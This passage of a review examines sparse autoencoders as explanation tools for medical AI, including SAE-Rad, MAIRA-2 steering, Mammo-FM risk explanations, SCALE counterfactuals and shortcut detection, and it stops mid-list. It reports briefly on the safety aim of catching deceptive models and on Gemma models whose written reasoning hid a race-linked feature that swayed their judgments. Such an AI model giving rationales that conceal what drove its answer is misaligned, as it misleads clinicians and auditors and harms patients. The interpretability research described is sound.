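# Sparse autoencoders as explanation tools for clinical and regulated AI

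## How sparse autoencoders work and why they reached medicine

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal numbers of a larger one as a short list of active features, which researchers hope people can name. Researchers studying language model safety adopted the method in 2023 to find out what those models represent internally. From 2024, other groups trained sparse autoencoders on models that process tissue slides, chest X-rays and mammograms. They often argued that clinicians need explanations they can trust and that regulators require them.

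### From a tissue slide to a list of numbers

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data so that other people can reuse its outputs for many tasks. *A General-Purpose Self-Supervised Model for Computational Pathology* (2023) introduced one called UNI, which was trained on more than 100 million patches of tissue from 100,426 slides, without labels from pathologists. UNI only turns a patch of tissue into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. A second model, usually much smaller, then learns to grade a tumour or predict a relapse from that list.

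Pathologists grade prostate cancer by how its glands are structured, on a scale of Gleason patterns from 3 (glands still well formed) to 5 (cords, solid sheets, dead tissue). Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, automated this grading by dividing each biopsy slide into squares about 128 micrometres wide and passing them through UNI2-h, a later model in the UNI line. They averaged the output of the 18th of its 24 processing blocks over small areas, which gave 16 embeddings per square. Each embedding was a list of 1,536 numbers describing an area of tissue about 32 micrometres wide.

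None of the 1,536 numbers in the embedding has a predefined meaning. *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) notes that pathology embeddings also mix biology with the effects of staining, tissue preparation and the scanner, so it is hard to tell which dimensions reflect the tumour and which reflect these laboratory effects.

Interpretability researchers had found a similar problem in other networks, where single units seemed to respond to several unrelated things. They call such a unit polysemantic, and a unit that responds to one recognisable concept monosemantic. The standard example of a polysemantic unit is one in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The AI company Anthropic (2023) repeated this example when it made its own case for sparse autoencoders.

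The usual explanation is a hypothesis called superposition. A space of 1,536 dimensions has room for only 1,536 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore store more concepts than its embedding has numbers by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, which is tolerable as long as few concepts occur at once, and that seems a reasonable assumption for a patch of tissue 32 micrometres across. If the hypothesis holds, each number in the embedding blends many concepts, and the directions are the units worth studying.

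### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used one of the simplest forms. An encoder turns the embedding $x$ into a list of feature strengths $c$, and a decoder uses the strengths to build an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

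ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each row of the matrix $M$ is a feature's direction $f_i$, so the decoder simply adds up directions, each multiplied by its strength. (Later versions mostly give the encoder and the decoder separate matrices.) Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to make the following loss small:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of all the strengths multiplied by a constant $\alpha$ that the researcher chooses. Cunningham and colleagues fixed the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise, the network could lower the penalty by making directions longer and strengths smaller, without using fewer directions.

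A sparse autoencoder usually has more features than the embedding has numbers. Zafeiriou and colleagues used 2,048 features for 1,536 numbers, and Witte and colleagues used 3,840 for 768. Only a few features are active on a given input, about 48 of the 2,048 in the prostate model.

Researchers choose how few features are active. When Cunningham and colleagues varied $\alpha$, accuracy fell smoothly as sparsity rose, with no sharp bend to mark a natural stopping point. In an appendix, they took this as some evidence that no single correct decomposition exists, which matters a good deal if someone later presents the features as *the* reasons for a diagnosis.

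Later variants change how training enforces sparsity. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ strongest features for each input. BatchTopK, the version in the prostate model, applies the limit to a whole batch, so a complicated piece of tissue can have more active features than a plain one. Matryoshka training also requires the early features to rebuild the embedding without the later ones. The prostate model's training averaged the error over reconstructions from the first 512, the first 1,024 and all 2,048 features.

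### A worked example: active or used?

An embedding with only two numbers, $(3, 4)$, can be rebuilt exactly as five times the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, or as three times $(1, 0)$ plus four times $(0, 1)$. All three directions have length 1 and both reconstructions have zero error, so only the penalty can separate them. With $\alpha = 1$, the penalty is 5 for the single diagonal feature and 3 + 4 = 7 for the pair of axis features, so training favours the diagonal.

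(Strictly, the penalty also pulls the strength itself down. A strength of 4.5 gives an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 4.5, which total 4.75 and beat the exact answer. TopK has no penalty and avoids this bias. With $K = 1$ and all three directions on offer, the encoder can score them by their overlap with the embedding, at 5, 3 and 4, and keep the diagonal at its full strength.)

The autoencoder learns the diagonal because it is shorter. This result depends on the data and the penalty, and no prediction has been involved so far. If the training set held many embeddings such as $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, the autoencoder would need the axis features as well.

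Suppose we describe the embedding with the axis features and add a classifier whose score is the embedding's first number. The stronger feature, $(0, 1)$, is active with a strength of 4, but the classifier does not use it. Setting it to zero changes the embedding to $(3, 0)$ and leaves the score at 3, while setting $(1, 0)$ to zero instead lowers the score to 0.

Setting the diagonal feature to zero takes the score from 3 to 0, so the classifier depends on it. But suppose a pathologist had named the feature after a tissue property that appears only in the second number. The name would describe something real and the removal test would be positive, even though the property had played no part in the score.

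Zafeiriou and colleagues make the same distinction in their prostate system. They report the share of total activation that falls on the named features, and they separately test whether removing those features changes the grade.

### How features get names

Training gives features directions and strengths, but no names. Researchers usually name a feature by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. Cunningham and colleagues used language models to do this. GPT-4 wrote a description based on five strongly activating text fragments. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's strength on ten other fragments, five strongly activating and five random, and the feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. A feature for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, while one that GPT-4 described as legal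 terms and court cases scored 0.19. Average scores dropped markedly when the test used only random fragments, as one would expect if a description written from the strongest examples fits those examples best.

To interpret a feature in images, researchers look at the patches that activate it most. In *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) had a language model interpret features indirectly, from the radiology reports of the X-rays that activated them most.

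Zafeiriou and colleagues instead started with the names. Panels of three pathologists had outlined nine kinds of tissue architecture, such as sieve-like cribriform glands, on 1,015 small tissue cores. A further round of training on 812 of the cores linked features to these outlines through learned switches, and a feature took a name if its switch ended up more than half open. For the six architectures with enough examples, this named 69 features and left 1,979 unnamed. This training also adjusted the encoder and decoder, so the pathologists' categories partly shaped the features named after them.

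A feature's name can fit the first images someone checks and still be wrong. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) found a feature in the image model CLIP that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the paving of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina, so "Brazil" seems a fair name. When they looked for a counterpart in another model, DINOv2, they found a feature that also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the images that activated it most strongly in a large general collection were of lamps.

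Naming a unit after the inputs that activate it also leaves out its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 that makes the model more likely to output "John" in response to two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A machine-written summary of the inputs that activate this neuron does not mention "John".

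### How feature removal works

Feature removal, also called ablation, tests for use. Stevens and colleagues set out the steps for a vision model:

1. Encode the embedding and rebuild it.
2. Record the error, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Change the strength of the chosen feature, to zero in the case of removal.
4. Decode the altered strengths.
5. Add the error $e$ back.
6. Run the rest of the model on the result and compare its output with the original output.

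Adding the error back is easy to overlook, but without it, a researcher could mistake damage from poor reconstruction for the effect of the missing feature. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in a small language model with their reconstruction, without removing any features, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 25 to 40. However, the correction also restores whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, which may include traces of the concept being tested.

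Ideally, removing a feature has a specific, predictable effect. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that activates on apostrophes, the main effect was to lower the model's score for "s" as the next token.

The prostate system needs no decoding, because its grading network takes the feature strengths as its input. Zafeiriou and colleagues set the named features to zero and leave the rest unchanged. For comparison, they also remove 20 random sets of unnamed features, equal in number and similar in how often they fire, because removing any group of active features might disrupt the network. Witte and colleagues also zero features, choosing those that best distinguish two scanners, but they do so before training a classifier to predict relapse. They can therefore measure how well a classifier does without that information, but not whether an existing classifier was relying on it.

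### The original aim, and a dispute about the premise

The language-model researchers who developed these tools had AI safety in mind. Cunningham and colleagues ended their 2023 paper with an "ambitious dream" of enumerative safety, which means explaining a model's computations through a complete list of its features and so guaranteeing that it will not behave dangerously, for example by deceiving people. Their own reconstructions were incomplete, so they could not support such a guarantee.

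Confidence in sparse autoencoders has since fallen. Peng and colleagues describe two large evaluations in which they did worse than simple methods at detecting concepts and at steering a model's output. In one, across 113 detection tasks, classifiers that used the sparse features did not beat those that used the original embeddings. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then gave the method a lower priority. Peng and colleagues reply that these tasks all start from a concept the researcher already has in mind, and that sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts nobody thought to look for, such as spurious correlations in a health model. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term programme of breaking models fully into interpretable parts and towards work with more immediate use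 in safety.

In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this premise in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argued that neurons mostly do not mix unrelated concepts and that the field, Cammarata included, had misread its best-known examples. The cat-and-car neuron, in Cammarata's view, responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main job and about another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

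Other measurements support this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. In November Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. This result doesn't rule out a neuron contributing unrelated concepts at different times. Cammarata's colleagues are also a little more guarded. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that most neurons have one function or one dominant function, but concede that some are polysemantic.

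The dispute is unresolved. In August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), also from Anthropic, still took polysemantic neurons and superposition as their starting point in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Scale is also a question. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in one model's specialised sub-networks, its loss rose by only 2.9%. Allowing the same rise in loss, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each piece of text but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

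The figures above come from language models, so somebody would have to check how far they apply to a pathology model. They also concern neurons, which sit in an intermediate layer inside each processing block. An embedding like the one in the prostate example is the running total that the blocks read from and add to, and the older argument looks stronger there. Cunningham and colleagues found the individual coordinates of this running total no easier to interpret than random directions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the running total but not in the neurons. So Cammarata could be right about neurons, and a sparse autoencoder could still be a sensible tool for embeddings. The claim that sparse autoencoders are the only way to interpret the model would be weaker, though, since a developer could also try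 to study its neurons directly.

### Why medicine took the method up, and for which job

By 2024, there were few technical barriers to using sparse autoencoders in medicine. Pathology and radiology had foundation models of the same general design as language models, and a sparse autoencoder can be trained on their embeddings alone, without labels or retraining the large model. Cunningham and colleagues could train one on a small language model in under an hour on a single graphics card. Le and colleagues trained one on a pathology model in 2024, and sparse autoencoders for radiology models followed within months.

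The stated reasons for using sparse autoencoders in medicine were mostly about explanation. The usual explanation for an image model is a heatmap, which marks the region that mattered. Zafeiriou and colleagues objected that a heatmap may mark the right tissue without showing which of the structures pathologists rely on are there. They also cited clinical trust and the EU AI Act's emphasis on transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems. Abdulaal and colleagues worried that the text of an automated radiology report might not be faithful, meaning it might not describe what the image model had computed. They hoped that a method that exposed the computation would earn more trust.

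These reasons conflate two jobs, user-facing rationale and internal verification. A user-facing rationale helps a clinician or patient understand an output and decide whether to accept it. One example is a map of cribriform glands beside a Gleason grade, which should be judged by whether pathologists decide better with it than without it. Internal verification tests what a model computes, including whether it relies on something it should not. Witte and colleagues do this when they search an embedding for features that track the scanner. The developer or an auditor needs that result, but it is of little use to a urologist discussing relapse risk with a patient.

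The same feature can serve both jobs, but success at one does not ensure success at the other. Suppose that $(0, 1)$ in the worked example were the feature for cribriform glands. A pathologist could see the glands on the slide, agree with the name and reasonably accept the grade, even though the classifier had produced its score from the other number.

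## The case for explanations that clinicians can read

The argument for showing sparse features to clinicians starts from how they work. Radiologists write their conclusions in reports, and other people act on them. *Teaching Large Language Models to Think Like Clinicians* notes that doctors scrutinise, discuss, revise and justify their decisions, so a correct diagnosis without a clear rationale is not enough. If a surgeon asks why a tumour has a high grade, a classifier score of 0.91 is little help.

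Doctors mostly give their reasons as named findings. A pathologist who assigns Gleason pattern 4 can point to cribriform glands, and a colleague can look at the same slide and disagree. A colleague can't dispute a single number in an embedding this way, because it doesn't name a finding. In *Mammo-FM*, Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025) argue that clinicians reason in language and rely on clinical descriptors when they decide whether to trust a model.

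Sparse autoencoders seem well placed to supply such findings. A language model can also explain its own diagnosis in fluent prose, but Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, warn that this gives the most fitting explanation, which is not necessarily what the model considered. A sparse feature at least comes from the model's own embedding. Developers also don't have to list the findings in advance, as they do for a concept bottleneck model, which predicts a fixed set of named concepts before the diagnosis. Abdulaal and colleagues' chest X-ray autoencoder has features for deep brain stimulators, body piercings and inverted images, which few people would have thought to list.

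The argument also has a regulatory version, for which Zafeiriou and colleagues cited the EU AI Act. If a clinician has to understand an output before accepting or overriding it, then justifying predictions by concepts that developers and clinicians share looks like a natural way to comply. (Whether the law asks for explanations of this kind is a separate question.)

To cite a finding as the reason for a prediction, a clinician needs more than a readable name. The name must be correct, and the prediction must depend on the feature it labels. Existing systems vary widely in how well they meet these two conditions.

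### SAE-Rad: a report written from features

Abdulaal and colleagues made the most direct attempt in 2024 with SAE-Rad, which writes the findings section of a chest X-ray report. They used MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays with the reports radiologists wrote for them, and took 239,931 images for training and 3,403 for testing. The system works in four steps:

1. Rad-DINO, an existing image model tuned on chest X-rays, turns the X-ray into one embedding of 768 numbers.
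2. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the embedding using 49,152 features, of which about 14 are active on an average image.
3. Each feature needs a description, which the researchers prepare once. They take the ten training images that activate the feature most and give the ten matching reports to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, which writes down what the reports have in common.
4. For a new X-ray, a second call to Claude receives the descriptions of the active features, each with an importance score based on its strength, and turns them into a paragraph of at most five or six sentences.

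The third step involves a lot of judgement. In an example from the paper's appendix, most of the ten reports mentioned an enlarged heart, but only five mentioned an abnormal aorta. The prompt asked for the most precise description possible, and Claude described the feature as an enlarged heart with aortic abnormalities. A later patient with a large heart and a normal aorta might still activate the feature, and the second call would then receive a description of an aortic problem that the patient does not have.

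Abdulaal and colleagues compared SAE-Rad with three other report-writing models and a simple baseline that copies the report of the most similar training image. Their main measure was RadFact, in which a language model checks each generated sentence against the radiologist's report and each of the radiologist's sentences against the generated report. They also used Macro F1-14, which measures agreement on 14 common chest observations, giving each equal weight, and BLEU-4, which measures overlap in wording.

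| System | RadFact F1 | Macro F1-14 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied report | 30.0 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
| CheXagent | 36.9 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| SAE-Rad | 37.2 | 34.3 | 1.9 |
| MAIRA-1 | 47.8 | 38.6 | 14.2 |
| MAIRA-2 | 50.4 | 41.6 | 23.1 |

Abdulaal and colleagues ran CheXagent, a public model trained on 1.1 million scans, themselves. For Microsoft's MAIRA-1 and its successor MAIRA-2, they quoted the developers' published figures. SAE-Rad and CheXagent score about the same on RadFact. SAE-Rad scores much higher on the 14 observations, but CheXagent is a weak comparison there because even the copied reports beat it. Both MAIRA models clearly outperform SAE-Rad on all three measures. Still, the autoencoder cost an estimated $3.25 to train, compared with $4,000 for MAIRA-2, and a short list of its features evidently captures much of what a radiologist would report.

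The reader study is much weaker evidence. One UK trainee radiologist reviewed the reports that SAE-Rad, CheXagent and the copying baseline produced for ten X-rays (30 reports and 165 sentences in total), without knowing which system had produced which. The radiologist changed or deleted most of the sentences from all three systems (76% for SAE-Rad, 84% for CheXagent and 80% for the copying baseline).

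Abdulaal and colleagues put more weight on errors with a significant clinical impact, which affected three of SAE-Rad's 59 sentences, eight of CheXagent's 62 and five of the baseline's 44. They describe SAE-Rad's errors as significantly fewer but give no statistical test. Fisher's exact test on the counts for SAE-Rad and CheXagent gives a p-value of about 0.2, and even that test assumes that sentences from the same report are independent. The study also measured only report quality, and the radiologist did not use the features to understand or challenge anything.

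### Is the report "verifiably faithful"?

Abdulaal and colleagues call SAE-Rad "verifiably faithful" to the underlying image model. This is partly right, because SAE-Rad writes its report from the active features rather than using them afterwards to explain a report that another process produced.

The researchers also tested two features, one for pacemakers and one for enlarged hearts. They changed each feature's strength, decoded the result and had an image generator draw an X-ray to match the altered embedding. Raising the pacemaker feature made a pacemaker appear, setting it to zero removed it, and the difference between the two images showed its location. In a short summary of the work, Abdulaal and colleagues say this lets them highlight where in the X-ray each sentence of the report comes from. However, they tested only two of the 49,152 features and chose both by hand.

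The wording of the report is harder to defend. Each description comes from ten reports about other patients, so it can include anything those reports shared, even if the image model doesn't represent it. Claude also has considerable freedom in the second call. It is warned that some descriptions may be inaccurate or only loosely related to the X-ray, told to settle conflicts by importance score or by majority, and invited to discuss implications and make deductions.

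The second call can also receive the reason for the examination and up to three of the patient's earlier reports. In a test on 60 X-rays with an earlier version of the prompts, adding this material raised the RadFact F1 score from 32.7 to 38.5. One published example describes the patient's lungs as stable compared with earlier imaging. Rad-DINO had processed only one image, so the comparison must have come from text. A radiologist reading the report cannot tell which sentences are based on the X-ray and which on the patient's file.

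Developers could fix some of this. Abdulaal and colleagues point out that a program could join the descriptions without a second call to Claude, so that each sentence would trace back to one feature. The descriptions could still be wrong, but someone could check them one at a time.

A more basic limit is that Rad-DINO does not diagnose anything. It produces an embedding, and SAE-Rad describes in readable terms what the embedding contains. Unlike in the earlier worked example, there is no classifier score for the active features to explain. If a hospital used a separate classifier on the same embeddings to flag pneumonia, a doctor might learn from SAE-Rad's report that the embedding also represents a pacemaker and an enlarged heart, but not whether either affected the flag.

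### Steering a model that writes reports

A sparse autoencoder inside the report-writing model itself avoids this last problem, because researchers can change a feature and see whether the report changes. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, did this with MAIRA-2. The model combines an image encoder with a 32-block language model, and can take in earlier X-rays and reports as well as the current image. They trained their autoencoder on embeddings from a middle block, each a list of 4,096 numbers for one piece of text or one image. The autoencoder had 16,384 features, with an average of 256 active at a time. That is too many for a clinician to read, so a system built on these features would have to select a few, and the selection would become part of the explanation.

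Bouzid and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each feature from 50 examples, half of which activated it strongly and half not at all. A language model then used the description to predict which of up to 200 new examples would activate the feature. The researchers scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted activations that were real with the share of real activations that were predicted. Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, while 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

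These figures are more informative than a set of good examples, because Bouzid and colleagues scored nearly every feature, while most earlier studies reported on a selection. The figures may also somewhat understate how interpretable the features are. The researchers gave GPT-4o only text because they doubted it could read chest X-rays reliably, so a meaningful feature that tracks something visible could still get a poor description.

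The best-described features include several that a radiologist would easily recognise, such as chest tube placement or removal (0.96) and a twisted or calcified aorta (0.89). Others concern report writers' habits, such as using the word "however" (0.93) and telephoning a colleague about an urgent finding (0.86). Both habits are probably real patterns that the model has learned, but neither would be a medical reason for a conclusion.

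Bouzid and colleagues then steered MAIRA-2 by adding ten times a feature's direction to the embedding of every piece of text and image while the model wrote a report. A language model compared the new report with the original. Ideally, steering with the feature for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) would add an effusion to the report and change nothing else.

They tried this on 7,906 X-ray studies with a set of well-described features, and it seldom worked so cleanly. Even for the most successful feature, only 11.3% of reports changed solely in the intended way. Overall, unintended changes were more common than intended ones, and in about 35% of cases nothing changed. Steering with the telephone feature added two unrelated findings to one report, a collapsed lung and a second effusion.

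A failed steering attempt doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature. If a report already describes fluid around both lungs, adding more of the effusion feature should change nothing. Adding ten times the feature's direction at every position is also a crude intervention, and the language model that judged the changes could make mistakes. But the telephone feature had a high naming score, and its effect on the report was still unrelated to its name.

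In MAIRA-2, a physician who amplified a well-named feature would usually have changed something in the report other than what the name describes, or nothing at all. This is a problem for Metzger and colleagues' suggestion that physicians might amplify chosen features to make a medical language model follow their guidelines and preferences. They hope this would give physicians more explicit control than prompting does.

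### Attaching a sentence to a cancer risk

Ghosh and colleagues started from a prediction and looked for the features behind it. They trained a foundation model, Mammo-FM, on 821,326 mammograms from 140,677 patients to place images and report text in a shared embedding space. They then used its image encoder in two models that estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years. They trained one of the two to reproduce the estimates of MIRAI, an established risk model that is difficult to interpret. This new model ranked patients almost as well as MIRAI, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.87. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random woman who develops cancer above a random woman who does not.) However, any explanation applies to the new model, not to MIRAI.

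The explanation has three parts. Ghosh and colleagues first trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on small areas of the mammogram, and ranked the features by Shapley value. This is a feature's average effect on the predicted risk $r$ when the features are switched on one after another in random order:

$$\phi_i \approx \frac{1}{100}\sum_{\pi}\left[r(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - r(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

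Here $\pi$ is one of 100 random orders and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before feature $i$ in that order. Suppose a model has only two features, A and B, and predicts a risk of 1% with neither, 3% with A alone, 1% with B alone and 7% with both. If A comes first, it adds 2 percentage points and B then adds 4. If B comes first, it adds nothing and A then adds 6. Averaged over the two orders, A adds 4 points and B adds 2, which together account for the whole rise from 1% to 7%. B gets credit for its effect in combination with A, which we would miss by switching on B alone.

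This ranking comes much closer to giving a reason for the prediction than SAE-Rad's list, because it measures changes in the risk score. But many of the combinations the method tests would never occur in a real mammogram, and 100 orders are very few of those possible. The method also shows what raises the model's estimate, not what causes cancer, although Ghosh and colleagues refer to the features "most causally linked to breast cancer risk".

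The second part of the explanation is a heatmap showing where in the mammogram a high-ranking feature is active. The third is a sentence from the patient's radiology report, chosen separately for each high-ranking feature. The method measures how similar the image is to every sentence in the report in the shared embedding space, then sets the feature to zero and measures again. It chooses the sentence whose similarity to the image falls most.

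Doctors would find such a sentence easy to read because a radiologist wrote it about this patient. But the method can only choose among statements already in the report, and as Ghosh and colleagues describe the procedure, it always selects one, even if that sentence's score barely falls in the removal test. That test measures image-text similarity rather than risk, so a feature could raise the risk score because of one property of the tissue and match the sentence because of another.

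Suitable sentences may also be scarce where they would be most useful. The Boston data that Ghosh and colleagues used for the risk models include 1,041 examinations from women who developed cancer within five years. Radiologists had scored 620 of these BI-RADS 1, meaning they saw nothing abnormal. A risk model is valuable in these cases because it may pick up something the radiologist did not describe. The report then has no finding to quote, so the method has to attach a sentence about something else.

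### Redrawing the tissue

Pathologists could also look at an altered slide instead of reading a name. In *SCALE*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) built a system that changes the tissue in a slide until a classifier's output changes. The result is a counterfactual explanation, which shows what would have had to be different for the classifier to give another answer. They used UNI2-h, the same foundation model as in the prostate grading system, and trained an autoencoder with 12,288 features on 141 million squares of tissue from 32 groups of cancer cases.

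To turn normal colon into tumour, for example, SCALE selects the feature that differs most between the two classes in the areas the classifier weights most heavily. It takes the ten squares that activate this feature most and averages their complete lists of feature strengths, which gives a prototype $p$. For each square to be edited, it moves the feature strengths $z$ most of the way towards the prototype:

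$$z' = (1 - s)z + sp, \qquad s = 0.9$$

SCALE decodes $z'$ and mixes the result into the original embedding at a weight of 10%. An image generator then draws new tissue from the mixed embedding, using the surrounding tissue as context so that the edges match. Finally, the same foundation model and classifier process the edited slide. This last step tests the actual classifier on an actual image, which a pathologist can also look at.

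Qin and colleagues tried nine such changes on 134 slides. The classifier's probability for the target class generally rose as they edited more tissue, but at very different rates. For colon, it approached 1.0 after they edited about 6% of the tissue squares. Changing Gleason pattern 4 to pattern 5 raised it above 0.9 after only about 1%. When they edited head and neck tumours to look as if human papillomavirus had caused them, the probability reached only about 0.7, even after they changed all the tissue. A heatmap could not have shown how much of each tissue pattern the classifier needs.

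Six pathologists then judged 30 cases, two to a case. In 58 of the 60 assessments, they found SCALE's image closer to the target class than the original slide was, which is good evidence that pathologists recognise what SCALE has drawn. They also rated SCALE's image the most plausible in 55 of the 60, but only relative to images from two simplified versions of SCALE, one of which left visible seams. Qin and colleagues did not test whether the images would help anyone make a better diagnosis.

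They argue that people can trust a counterfactual as evidence about the model only if the tissue is plausible and the target is recognisable. But these properties don't show what the model responded to. The image generator redraws whole squares of tissue, so it may alter colour and fine texture along with the glands. A pathologist could correctly recognise the new glands while the classifier reacted to the colour. Testing this would require further edits that change the colour but not the glands.

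The generated images are also less closely tied to named features than they first appear. When Qin and colleagues tried to steer with a single feature, the generator often produced unintended changes or visible artefacts. SCALE works better because it moves all the feature strengths towards the prototype. A label such as "keratinisation" (the build-up of a tough protein in some tumours) therefore describes the feature used to select the prototype, but many other features change too. The image may well be a better explanation than the label, but it does not show that the classifier relies on the named feature.

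### What a clinician would see

Metzger and colleagues offer the fullest proposal for showing sparse features to doctors at work, but they report no experiments. They imagine an electronic health record that displays the most important features at several stages of a language model's processing, as a flowchart or in plain language, along with the source of the information and an indication of uncertainty. In their example, a model suggests acute heart failure, and the screen shows features for fluid in the lung tissue, an enlarged heart on X-ray, congestive heart failure, and the blood thinner Xarelto.

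A doctor would probably accept the first two as reasons. The third comes close to restating the diagnosis, and the fourth, Xarelto, is a drug that patients take for other conditions. The Xarelto feature might reflect something the model has learned about which patients have heart failure, or it might be active just because the drug is in the chart. All four features could be active without the model having used any of them.

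Metzger and colleagues call sparse autoencoders "post hoc auditing tools rather than clinical validation tools" and say that their features cannot establish that a recommendation is correct or safe. They also warn against treating feature activity across several layers as a faithful reconstruction of the model's reasoning. But their proposed screen would show the features to a doctor who is deciding about a patient, and the doctor would naturally read them as reasons for the recommendation.

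Physicians may also agree less on what to name a feature than the argument for common concepts assumes. Metzger and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to chest pain, the ST segment of a heart tracing and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. One physician might name it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". Doctors distinguish these conditions partly by whether troponin rises, so a colleague who saw only the name could draw the wrong conclusion about the patient. Metzger and colleagues recommend that developers keep every reviewer's label, report how often reviewers agree and show the disagreement to the physicians who use the system.

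## The case for using sparse features to check the model

Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, which shows up clearly on an X-ray. A model trained on hospital images can therefore learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a test by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, in which a pneumothorax model had an AUROC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on X-rays without them. The model would be most useful for patients without a drain, because they may still need a diagnosis, but it performed worse on their X-rays.

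Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. Some value sparse features mainly for internal checks that can find shortcuts before a model harms anyone, even if clinicians never see the features.

### Why look inside the model at all?

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the drain problem without a sparse autoencoder, by comparing two groups of images. But they had to suspect drains first and know which images contained one. Peng and colleagues recommend using sparse autoencoders to find cues that nobody has thought of.

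Heatmaps are less help here, partly because they don't identify the structure that mattered. Some also look equally convincing when the model's weights are random, as the radiology resident Khosravi notes in *Beyond Explainability*. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) compares neural networks with aeroplanes. Engineers can validate an aeroplane partly because they know what each component does, and Dreyer and colleagues want developers to be able to check a network's components in the same way.

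Asking a language model for its reasons is no substitute either. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used existing sparse autoencoders for two of Google's Gemma 2 models to find the features that best predicted a patient's race from hospital discharge notes. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. In both models, the best predictor was a feature that activated on phrases such as "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

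Ahsan and Wallace then raised this feature's strength while the model judged whether a patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising the strength of a feature for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the written reasoning mentioned race, so a reviewer who read only that reasoning would have missed the problem.

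Ahsan and Wallace chose how far to raise the feature partly based on how many "yes" answers resulted, so the experiment shows that the feature can change the answer, but not how much it affects the answer on an ordinary note.

### A background feature in a mammogram model

In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) checked whether Mammo-CLIP, a foundation model trained on mammograms and their reports, relied on things it shouldn't. The images came from VinDr-Mammo, which has about 20,000 mammograms from 5,000 patients, with labels for masses and suspicious calcifications (calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer). Nakka trained one autoencoder on the final layer of a version of Mammo-CLIP fine-tuned to detect calcifications, and used it for every experiment. The autoencoder converts the 2,048 numbers for each location in the image into 16,384 features.

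Nakka first tested the classifiers on the reconstructed embeddings. The fine-tuned models had an AUROC of 0.979 for calcifications and 0.855 for masses. Models that kept the original image encoder, with only a classifier trained on top, scored 0.933 and 0.763. Reconstruction lowered performance by less than 2% in every case, so on these data the autoencoder left out little that the classifiers needed.

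The next step was to find out which features the classifiers needed. Nakka ranked the features by their average strength, once over images with the finding and once over images without it, and ran two interventions:

- **Keep the top $k$:** retain the $k$ strongest features from each list and set all others to zero.
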